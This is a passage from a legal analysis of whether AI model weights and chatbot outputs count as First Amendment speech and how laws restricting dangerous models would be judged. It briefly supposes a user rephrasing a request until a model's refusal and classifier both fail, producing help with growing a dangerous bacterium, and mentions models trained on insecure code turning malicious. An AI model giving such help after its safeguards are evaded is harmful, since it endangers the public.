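A developer might also publish weights to make a point. Suppose one posts a model on the day a licensing law takes effect, with a note saying that nobody should need permission to share software. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to this protest. But the government could still enforce a law that had an important aim unrelated to the message and restricted no more expression than necessary. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare a safety rule for models to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The developer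 can also make the same point by publishing only the note.

The argument from users' needs seems the strongest of these for an ordinary release. It does not require a court to find a message in billions of numbers, and it reflects why most people download weights. But it protects access to useful models in general, so a rule that kept one dangerous model off the internet and left hundreds of others available might burden users very little.

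### Three difficult examples

Suppose a hospital builds a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. It has ten weights, one for each of nine symptoms and one that serves as a starting value. The model adds the starting value to the weights for the patient's symptoms, and a total above zero means that flu is likely. If the starting value is −3, the weight for fever is 2.5 and the weight for cough is 1, a patient with only a fever scores −0.5, and a patient who also has a cough scores 0.5. A doctor who reads the weights learns that fever is better evidence of flu than a cough.

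If the hospital prints these ten numbers in a medical journal, the First Amendment surely covers the article. If it loads them into a bedside monitor, it isn't using them to communicate with anyone. So people can read some weights, and the same numbers can be speech in one setting and a machine part in another. The Third Circuit's factors handle this example well because they concern who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. A rule that all weights are speech, or that none are, would give the wrong result in one of the two settings.

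Suppose a laboratory partly decodes a language model's weights and finds a group that detects whether a text is in French. Its paper explaining the discovery is speech, including any weights printed in it. It is harder to say whether the laboratory may send the full file of weights to a foreign team that wants to check the result.

A laboratory sending weights to a foreign team to test a claim resembles the peer review that impressed the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein*. The government could reply that scientists also exchange virus samples to check each other's work, and nobody considers the virus speech. Kerr's padlock analogy supports the government, because the foreign team learns how this model works. The laboratory would have a better argument if the decoded weights revealed something about the outside world, such as a pattern in human genes that biologists had missed.

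Better decoding methods will make weights more readable to people. That would weaken the case against protecting weights as speech, but perhaps not by much, since most people would still download a model to run it rather than to read it.

A model trained on protein sequences contains no record of human language, so Paradis's main argument does not apply to it. He sets such models aside, assuming they get whatever protection other scientific data gets. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein give protein design as an example of a use of AI that is not expressive at all. The developer could still cite *Sorrell* or argue that the weights describe how natural proteins vary, but would find it hard to deny that most users want them for designing new molecules.

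Paradis's approach has an awkward consequence for biology. If a protein model and a general-purpose language model were equally good at designing a toxin, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny to restrict the language model's weights but might face an easier test for the protein model's. Paradis could answer that restricting the language model also affects essays, translations and other uses. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what users lose rather than on what the weights are made of. It is also harder to apply when a developer trains one model on both scientific papers and protein sequences.

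### Positions and litigation since 2025

Legal writers who have addressed weights directly in the past two years have mostly opposed protecting them as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write and discuss in readable code, but not the weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive although its lift shafts and foundations are not. They acknowledge that expression and function are harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce language. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, calling weights "predominantly functional" and describing sharing them as conduct, but it allows that people may have a right to receive a model's outputs.

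Civil-liberties groups start from the encryption cases instead. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued under the heading "Code Is Still Speech" that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the same free-speech concerns as the old controls on encryption. Rozenshtein objects to that slogan, because *Bernstein* held only that something can be speech even though it is code. EFF also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the slogan, that freedom of expression requires access to software tools. This is close to the argument from users' needs and applies to hosted models as well as weights. EFF accepts that AI models raise new questions and that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

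Several of these groups have also supported Anthropic in a separate lawsuit against the Department of War. According to EFF, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Cato Institute joined a brief arguing that a developer's choices in designing a model are protected expression, and summarises it in *Anthropic v. Department of War*. If a court accepted that argument, Paradis's point about editorial judgment would be stronger.

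Anthropic could win without a ruling on whether weights are speech, because the government may not punish a company for what it says in public, whether or not its product is also speech. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the sanctions as retaliation for the company's public refusal. The court had already blocked the sanctions temporarily when the groups filed the brief in June.

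The Supreme Court may address the underlying rule about code sooner. The Supreme Court's *No. 26-184* (2026), the docket for Defense Distributed's petition, shows that the Court asked New Jersey in September to respond and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case. If it does, and if it prefers *Junger*'s approach, developers could argue that the function of weights should matter only when a court evaluates the government's reasons. If it turns the case down, a developer in the Third Circuit will have to include in its complaint the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out, explaining who wants the weights, what they would do with them, and what ideas they would get from them.

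## Whether outputs are speech

A court that refused to treat weights as speech could still decide that a model's answers are speech. People cannot read weights and rarely use them to exchange ideas, but anyone can read an answer about how vaccines work. The First Amendment would clearly cover the same words in a textbook. The model's answer is harder to classify because no human wrote it. The developer did not know that anyone would ask the question, the user did not know what the reply would be, and the model is not a person with constitutional rights.

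Lawyers have argued that outputs are protected speech based on the rights of the listener, the developer or the user. A court could accept one of these grounds and reject the others.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on the question came from a lawsuit over the death of a Florida teenager. He killed himself after a last exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people converse with invented characters. His mother sued, and the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech and that users had a right to receive them.

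In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway split this defence into two questions, as *The Listener's First Amendment* explains. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, because courts have often let sellers defend the interests of their customers. One of her examples was a beer vendor who challenged an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and at that stage Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what they had in common. She wanted to know why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were expressive.

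Conway left open whether outputs are speech. She was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, and she let the product-liability claims continue only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The Third Circuit took a similar approach nine months later, when it faulted Defense Distributed for not explaining what its gun files communicated. In both cases, the side claiming protection relied on a general category without adequately showing that its own material belonged in it.

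The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. Lyons argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, and writes that the court "punted."

Other courts may soon have to decide whether outputs are speech. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no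 duty to warn anyone. The widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge could still decide the case under ordinary liability law without ruling on the First Amendment question.

### The listener's right to receive information

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law limited the addressee's First Amendment rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home and declared that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas".

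Barthold (2026) builds his main argument on these cases in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He reasons that if Americans may read a hostile government's propaganda, they may also read a chatbot's answer, because its effect on the reader matters, not its origin. He concedes that *Stanley* was partly about privacy in the home. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes their view that the First Amendment protects "'speech' and not just speakers".

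The listener's right could also limit what the government may do to developers. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a bookseller faced punishment for stocking an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reasoned that such a bookseller would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Similarly, a developer penalized for every bad answer might block many good ones.

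In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison object that a right to hear speech applies only when there is speech to hear. They argue that a model predicts likely words without intending to communicate anything, so its output is not speech and users have little or no right to receive it. People had written the magazine in *Lamont* and made the films in *Stanley*. Atkinson and colleagues add that no binding American case protects anything created without significant, intentional human involvement. They cite a 1983 ruling in which a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat.

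The case about Blackie the cat is weak support for this objection. The court said that Blackie was not a person with rights of his own, but it did not decide whether the people of Augusta, Georgia, had a right to listen to him. The lack of precedent is stronger support, although courts had little reason to consider the question when almost everything people read had a human author.

Barthold replies that the Supreme Court has valued information for its own sake. He cites a 1986 opinion in which four justices described an interest in widening the range of ideas the public encounters, "wholly apart from the speaker's interest in self-expression." The speaker in that case was a company, so the opinion does not settle what happens when there is no speaker. But if outputs were entirely outside the First Amendment, Congress could forbid voters to ask a chatbot about the president's record, and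 they would have no free-speech objection.

In a paper he wrote alone, Salib argues that outputs are not protected speech but accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in receiving them. He compares a model to a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may still want to hear. On this view, the government would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to restrict the outputs.

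That wording echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Barthold thinks the case favours neither side. It concerned immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government, whereas *Lamont* concerned written material that had already arrived without its author. A chatbot's answer is more like the magazine in *Lamont* than the visitor in *Mandel*, so Salib's test may be too lenient for a rule about what Americans can read at home.

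The listener's location also matters because, as Salib notes, the First Amendment protects only people within American jurisdiction. A Canadian using Fable in California could therefore claim a right to its answers, but one in Toronto probably could not. American customers had a better claim against the June 2026 order, which targeted foreigners but cut off Americans too. The government could reply that their loss of access was a side effect, which would call for intermediate scrutiny at most.

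### The developer's editorial control

A developer might prefer to claim protection in its own name. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which Paradis cites in defence of weights, concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media companies remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court explained that selecting and arranging posts is the companies' own expression.

The Court did not need this explanation to decide the case. It sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws might cover. But a majority joined the explanation to guide those courts, so judges are likely to follow it. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that the Florida case is now going to trial.

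Barthold argues that AI developers are editors too, because they choose the training data, set the goals of later training and decide what the model should refuse. Salib reports that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also suggest that outputs are the creators' speech in many common cases. Barthold's best example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google for the pictures, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a developer can broadly shape outputs, though it suggests that Google had not foreseen these particular ones.

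Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a difficulty for this argument in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She wrote that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's own choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether any human would have made an expressive choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine what was hateful. Barrett left the question open, but Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this kind of case than to a company carrying out its own decision.

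Salib goes further, arguing that a general-purpose model often produces statements that its developer neither knows nor believes, unlike a video game, whose designer may have a story to tell. Later training on human ratings can make bad answers less common, but it does not let the developer compose the answers. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child may learn good manners but still speaks for herself. He adds that corporate ownership does not change this, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it.

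Barthold replies that judges have no sensible way to decide how much human choice is enough. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion in the library. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade had the right to exclude a gay group, even though they had let almost everyone else march and had not imposed a common theme.

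These comparisons are helpful but imperfect, because a developer sees almost none of its model's answers in advance and no other person wrote them. Pollock could look at a painting before he exhibited it, and every book in the library has an author.

Editorial control therefore seems better suited to protecting a developer's general rules than each individual answer. If a company trains its model not to write racist jokes, a law requiring the model to write them would override a decision people at the company made. An answer about the western corn rootworm usually reflects no comparable decision. The claim may be stronger for a narrower chatbot, such as one a church builds to explain its doctrine. Even Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection may apply when a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, although they do not think adding a minor filter is enough.

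A federal judge in California drew a related distinction in August 2026, when he refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of the users' interests and not free speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a critical account, says the ruling protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts apply this distinction to chatbots, developers will have more protection for their models' refusals than for the models' answers.

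The court in *Anthropic v. Department of War* need not settle the question of editorial control, because the retaliation claim concerns what Anthropic said in public. A manufacturer of any product could make the same claim if the government blacklisted it for criticising an official, whether or not the product itself was speech. In June 2026, while a court order temporarily blocked the sanctions, Anthropic was seeking summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial.

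### The user's own expression

If a woman drafts a letter to her senator with Claude, corrects it and sends it, the letter is her speech. The government could not ban it on the grounds that software supplied most of the words, just as it could not ban a politician's speech because an aide wrote it.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would extend First Amendment protection to AI programs as well as to the writing people produce with them. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes their comparison of these programs with "cameras and voice and video recorders". Barthold adds the example of a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 after a newspaper sued. A state cannot avoid the First Amendment simply by regulating the materials that speakers use.

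This argument works less well when the user is trying to learn something. Salib points out that people consult a model to get something new, so its answer is no more the user's speech than a human expert's answer would be. The user can make the answer her own speech by repeating it to others, but it is not yet hers when the model produces it, and users never repeat many of the answers they get. For those answers, she has to rely on her right as a listener.

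Salib agrees that models are useful tools for producing speech, and for that reason would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict them. The ink tax case suggests that some laws should face a stricter test. Minnesota's tax singled out the press. A ban on using AI to write about politics would also single out expression, but a rule requiring chatbot companies to secure their servers would not.

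A dispute in Minnesota could have tested the argument about tools. The state passed a law against "nudification" technology, which alters pictures so that someone appears undressed. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026, according to Techdirt's *strict scrutiny*. A judge ruled against the company in September. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises the judge for deciding that a loss of First Amendment rights was not "irreparable" because the company had waited almost three months to sue. That reason has no bearing on whether the pictures, or the software that makes them, count as speech.

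### How strong the protection would be

These writers disagree most about how strong a justification the government should need for a restriction. Barthold, for example, argues that strict scrutiny would apply to New York's Senate bill S7263 because it restricts speech by its content. He describes the bill as barring chatbots from giving any substantive response that could amount to practising medicine, law or certain other professions without a licence. He thinks it would fail because it could also stop a chatbot from explaining a statute or describing the treatments for an illness.

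Under Salib's approach, New York might need only a genuine interest in protecting patients and clients. If the court focused on the chatbot's use as a tool for speech, the bill would have to survive intermediate scrutiny and could fail because it is too broad. Atkinson and colleagues would normally require no First Amendment justification, because they consider almost none of a general-purpose model's outputs protected speech.

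Salib expects some restrictions to fail even his lighter tests. He thinks courts would be most likely to uphold rules on deadly outputs and least likely to uphold rules on racist ones. He wants lighter tests partly because nobody can fully predict a model's answers, so an effective safety law has to limit the answers themselves. Barthold worries more about a government telling AI systems what to say about a disputed election or the history of slavery.

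A judge could address both concerns by applying strict scrutiny to rules about opinions and a lighter test to rules about dangerous technical help, but existing law makes this difficult. If outputs are fully protected speech, a rule that singles out a subject normally faces strict scrutiny, even when it treats all opinions on that subject alike. A ban on answers about growing pathogens would therefore face strict scrutiny, although it favours no political view.

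### An answer that the developer tried to block

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse detailed questions about growing a dangerous bacterium, and adds a classifier to catch any answers that get through. An American user rephrases her question until both safeguards fail, and the model gives her a correct answer. The government then tries to fine the developer.

The developer would struggle to claim the answer as its own message. Barthold himself describes a company's efforts to keep its model from helping to build illegal weapons as an editorial choice. If so, the answer got through because that editing failed. The developer could argue that a newspaper keeps its protection when an article slips past the editor. But the First Amendment covers that article as its writer's speech, whatever the editor intended. The model's answer has no human writer, and the company had tried to prevent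 it.

*Hurley* gives the developer a somewhat better argument, because the parade organisers did not have to show that they had carefully chosen every marcher. A court might similarly treat the whole chatbot as one expressive product. This argument would help the developer challenge a government ban on the chatbot, but it would be less persuasive against a fine for a single answer that the developer's own rules prohibited.

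The developer has a stronger claim over the answers it wants to give. If the threat of fines leads it to make the model refuse doctors' ordinary questions about bacterial infections, the government has interfered with what the developer chose to offer. A law requiring the model to answer every question about pathogens would also override the developer's choice.

The user cannot easily call the answer her own expression, because she asked for information she did not have. If she is a journalist testing the safeguards, her article about how they failed is speech, but she can usually write it without printing the instructions.

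The user's right to receive information fits the case best. It does not depend on whether the developer meant to give her the answer, and a correct answer is useful to her even though nobody wrote it. It is harder to say who would defend that right in court. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights when the company wanted to provide the outputs they wanted to receive. A developer that tried to withhold an answer is unlikely to argue for the user's right to it, and a court might decide that their interests are too different for the developer to assert that right for her.

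The user could challenge the government's rule herself, but even if she won, she could not use the First Amendment to make a private company answer her. A ruling that the answer is speech would not necessarily protect the developer from the fine either. A human expert who gave the same instructions would be speaking, but in some circumstances could still commit a crime by teaching someone to make a weapon.

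## Which limits on dangerous technical information the First Amendment allows

If a court ruled that a model's weights or answers were speech, the government's chance of justifying a restriction on them would depend on why the restriction applied to them and whether it took effect before the speech occurred.

### How a court chooses the test

A judge first decides whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speech communicates. A rule can be content-based even if it favours no opinion. Such a rule normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored. It can fail by restricting too little speech as well as too much, but Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court said in 2015 that it need not be "perfectly tailored".

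Intermediate scrutiny applies when the government restricts expression for reasons unrelated to its message. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed intact cards to run the draft, regardless of what burning them expressed. Under the *O'Brien* test, a rule must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more expression than that interest requires. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add in *Lawfare* that the government need not choose the least restrictive method available.

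The Supreme Court used a similar test for a national security law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and upheld it unanimously. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, an aim unrelated to what those users said. The Court deferred to the government's reasonable predictions about what China might do, so the government did not have to prove that China had already taken the data. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, but it would still help the government defend a rule against a harm that has not yet happened.

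Lawyers disagree about which First Amendment test should apply to AI models. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that restricts weights because of what a model can do. Paradis would apply the *O'Brien* test to algorithms, because courts have long used it for instructions on subjects such as tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing, but he wants strict scrutiny for a language model's weights. Mark and Scher think a court could go either way on mandatory safety tests, because the tests are meant to detect dangerous abilities but examiners pass or fail a model based on the content of its text.

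In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held the government to a more demanding test than *O'Brien*. Federal law forbids "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations, including training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that *O'Brien* applied because the law regulated conduct. The Court disagreed because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they said, particularly on whether they passed on a specific skill or specialised knowledge.

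A developer could use this reasoning against a rule about biological capability. A program that unlocks DVDs works without anyone learning anything from it, but a model helps someone grow a pathogen largely by giving that person instructions. The government could reply that a weight file conveys no information to anyone until a computer runs it, and that the rule applies whatever users later ask the model. That reply is fairly strong for a rule about weights but weak for a rule about particular answers, which cause harm only if someone understands them.

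The government won *Holder* even under the stricter test. Mark and Scher emphasise that it did not have to show that either of the two groups was about to attack the United States. They think that releasing a dangerous open model would similarly strengthen violent groups, and that the risk of biological weapons would fit the precedent better than the more abstract risk of losing control of AI. But the law in *Holder* covered only support given to a listed group or under its direction, and the Court noted that people remained free to speak independently, even in the group's favour. A developer that posts weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, so the comparison is better support for the government's interest than for a broad ban on releasing weights.

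### Orders that stop publication

Courts are especially wary of prior restraints because the public cannot judge information it never sees. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing more, and the Supreme Court refused, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher present this as the general standard for a government order against publication. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, though later judges have relied on it.

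One of them was Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained "restricted data". Under the Atomic Energy Act, this covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some information about nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. The act forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

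Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that the government's theory was unusual because it allowed information to be restricted from the moment Morland wrote it down, even if he had worked it out for himself. The government did not have to show that an official had classified the information or that anyone had leaked it.

Warren granted the injunction. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers as historical material whose publication threatened little more than embarrassment, and noted that no specific statute had prohibited publishing them. He doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. The magazine argued that its facts were already public. Warren found that some of the concepts were not, and that selecting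 and combining the rest had taken skill. He also reasoned that a wrongful injunction would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly denying one could lead to an irreversible nuclear war.

Both of Warren's factual findings would be useful to a government trying to restrict a model. Developers' safety reports describe models giving this kind of help, which saves time and prevents errors but doesn't replace laboratories and materials. A model's protocol can also combine public facts into something new. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, warned Warren that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same problem.

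The case is still a weak precedent, because Warren was a trial judge issuing a preliminary order and no higher court reviewed it. The magazine later asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction because "the secret is out". Other newspapers had published the information, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, so the government dropped the case and the article appeared in November 1979. Warren also relied heavily on a statute about nuclear information, although he said he would have stopped the article without it. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply Stewart's standard to a law that classified AI research in the same way, and they doubt that a speculative risk would meet it without hard evidence.

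### Technical data sent abroad

The government has had more success restricting technical information sent to particular foreigners. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a California aerospace company gave French firms know-how for making missile parts after the State Department refused it a licence. Because the export rules, read broadly, could cover ordinary scientific exchange, the Ninth Circuit read them to cover only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the military list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The court ordered a new trial, but held that a licence requirement limited in this way was not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

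*United States v. Roth* (2011) shows how severely these rules can punish a scientist. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on plasma devices for Air Force drones. He let Chinese and Iranian graduate students use technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. He received a four-year sentence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction. His appeal concerned whether the rules covered the data and whether he knew he was breaking the law, so the decision adds little to the constitutional argument. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case that dealt with speech more directly. An engineer charged with exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, and a trial judge let the prosecution continue.

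*Edler* would give a developer a good argument against an order like the one of June 2026, which did not connect the models to a specific listed item or a recipient's known purpose. BIS could respond that *Edler*'s limits do not apply to the EAR because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the military export rules. But the court adopted those limits to avoid a constitutional problem, and the same problem would arise if BIS restricted unpublished scientific information under the EAR.

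### Instructions for a crime

The government can also punish speakers after they have spoken, or let victims sue. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought the book followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding the crime. Paladin argued that the First Amendment protects even advocacy of violence unless it is likely to incite immediate lawless action. The Fourth Circuit held that step-by-step help with murder was not abstract advocacy, and let the case proceed. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

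For the purposes of its motion, the publisher made the unusual concession that it had intended to assist criminals and had known they would use the book. The court suggested that the First Amendment would probably protect a publisher who merely foresaw that some reader might misuse a book. A developer that releases a model for general use and tries to prevent misuse looks much more like this second kind of publisher.

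Congress drew a similar line in 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), enacted in 1999. The statute makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, in either of these situations:

- The speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The speaker gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

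The maximum sentence is 20 years. Someone who uses a chatbot to write instructions for growing a pathogen and sends them to a friend who is planning an attack could be guilty. A company that posts model weights publicly is not guilty merely because it knows that someone may misuse them. Requiring intent or specific knowledge makes the statute easier to defend in court, but it means the statute does not cover careless releases. The government needs a rule about the model itself to prevent those.

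### A licence before release

Suppose Congress makes it a crime for a company to release a model without a federal licence if the model, with its safeguards removed, gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. If models are speech, this is a prior restraint, but Mark and Scher distinguish a licensing system from an order against publication. An agency that approves most applications under fixed rules is less threatening than a judge who forbids a newspaper to print a story, and courts will accept a licence requirement for speech if the procedure limits the licensing official's power.

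The main case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that they would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the censors could take too long and cinema owners had no assurance of a prompt court hearing. The Court held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the judge must rule quickly. Later cases add that the standards for refusing a licence must be clear.

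An "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company at once, has few of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | An "is informed" letter like the one of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use, but the letter did not explain the finding |
| A quick decision | The ban starts immediately and lasts until BIS grants a licence or withdraws the letter |
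| Prompt review in court | ECRA excludes most ordinary challenges, though a company can still bring constitutional claims |
| Government proves its case | The company has to apply, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal |

BIS must normally decide licence applications or refer them to the president within 90 days, though this period can be paused. Ninety days is a long time for a company whose customers have lost a service, and far longer than the film censors could expect to be allowed.

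The government would answer that *Freedman* does not apply. Mark and Scher explain that a content-neutral permit system, such as one for booking a public park, does not need *Freedman*'s procedures. But the Supreme Court said in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that even a park permit needs standards definite enough for a judge to review. The government could also cite *Edler*, in which the court accepted export licences for technical data without requiring *Freedman*'s procedures. A developer could cite the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, in which the court struck down encryption licences partly because they lacked those procedures.

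Congress could avoid much of this dispute by writing the safeguards into the law. It could publish the test that a model must pass, give the agency 30 days to act, and let the company release the model after that unless the agency persuades a judge to stop it. A law that let officials refuse any release "contrary to the national interest" would be much easier to attack. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein consider most safety rules constitutional, but they say a system might fail even intermediate scrutiny if the regulator rejects every safety certificate without reading it, or if the standard is deliberately set too high for anyone to meet.

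A developer could still object that having to pass safety tests changes more than a model's dangerous answers. Training affects models in ways nobody fully understands. Mark and Scher cite research in which models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations, and report that safety training can worsen some political biases. A company forced to retrain its model to pass a biology test might therefore also change the model's answers about politics. A court would be more troubled if officials had wanted that change or if better training methods could have avoided it. An unforeseen side effect fits the idea of an incidental burden, which intermediate scrutiny allows within limits.

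### A ban on posting powerful weights

If Congress made it a crime to post the weights of any model above a stated level of biological capability, without creating a licensing agency, each company would decide for itself whether its model exceeded that level, and prosecutors could charge it afterwards. Courts usually treat such a law as punishment after the fact, not as a prior restraint, even though it deters people in advance. If the government sought a court order to stop a particular upload, that order would be a prior restraint, and the developer would invoke the Pentagon Papers case.

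The ban would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if Congress defined the capability well. Preventing mass deaths is an important interest that does not depend on what opinions the model expresses. *TikTok* would help the government defend a prediction of attacks that have not happened. The company could still offer the model as a hosted service with safeguards, so the public would lose less than under a complete ban.

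A threshold based on training computation, like the one in ECCN 4E091, would fit the biological danger poorly. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit it better, but Congress would have to define that threshold precisely enough for companies to know when they are committing a crime.

Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis prefers, a developer's best evidence would be the models that people can already download. If an equally capable foreign model is freely available, banning the American one restricts speech and prevents little harm. *The Progressive* made the same argument about its article. The government could reply that the new model is easier to use or more reliable, as Warren found that Morland's article was more accurate and complete than anything already in print. A court would have to decide that on the evidence, and the answer could change within months as other developers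 release their models. In *TikTok*, the Court rejected the complaint that Congress had not restricted other companies that collect large amounts of data, but it was applying a test that is easier for the government to meet.

### A duty to publish safety information

A government that cannot keep a model off the market might instead require the developer to tell the public about the model's dangers, but the First Amendment also limits laws that compel speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts choose among three tests. Strict scrutiny is the default, because a law that dictates what someone must say is content-based. For commercial speech, such as advertising and product information, courts apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than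 necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. They have become less willing to do so since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Some judges have since treated scientific disagreement as controversy too. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have for this reason struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate.

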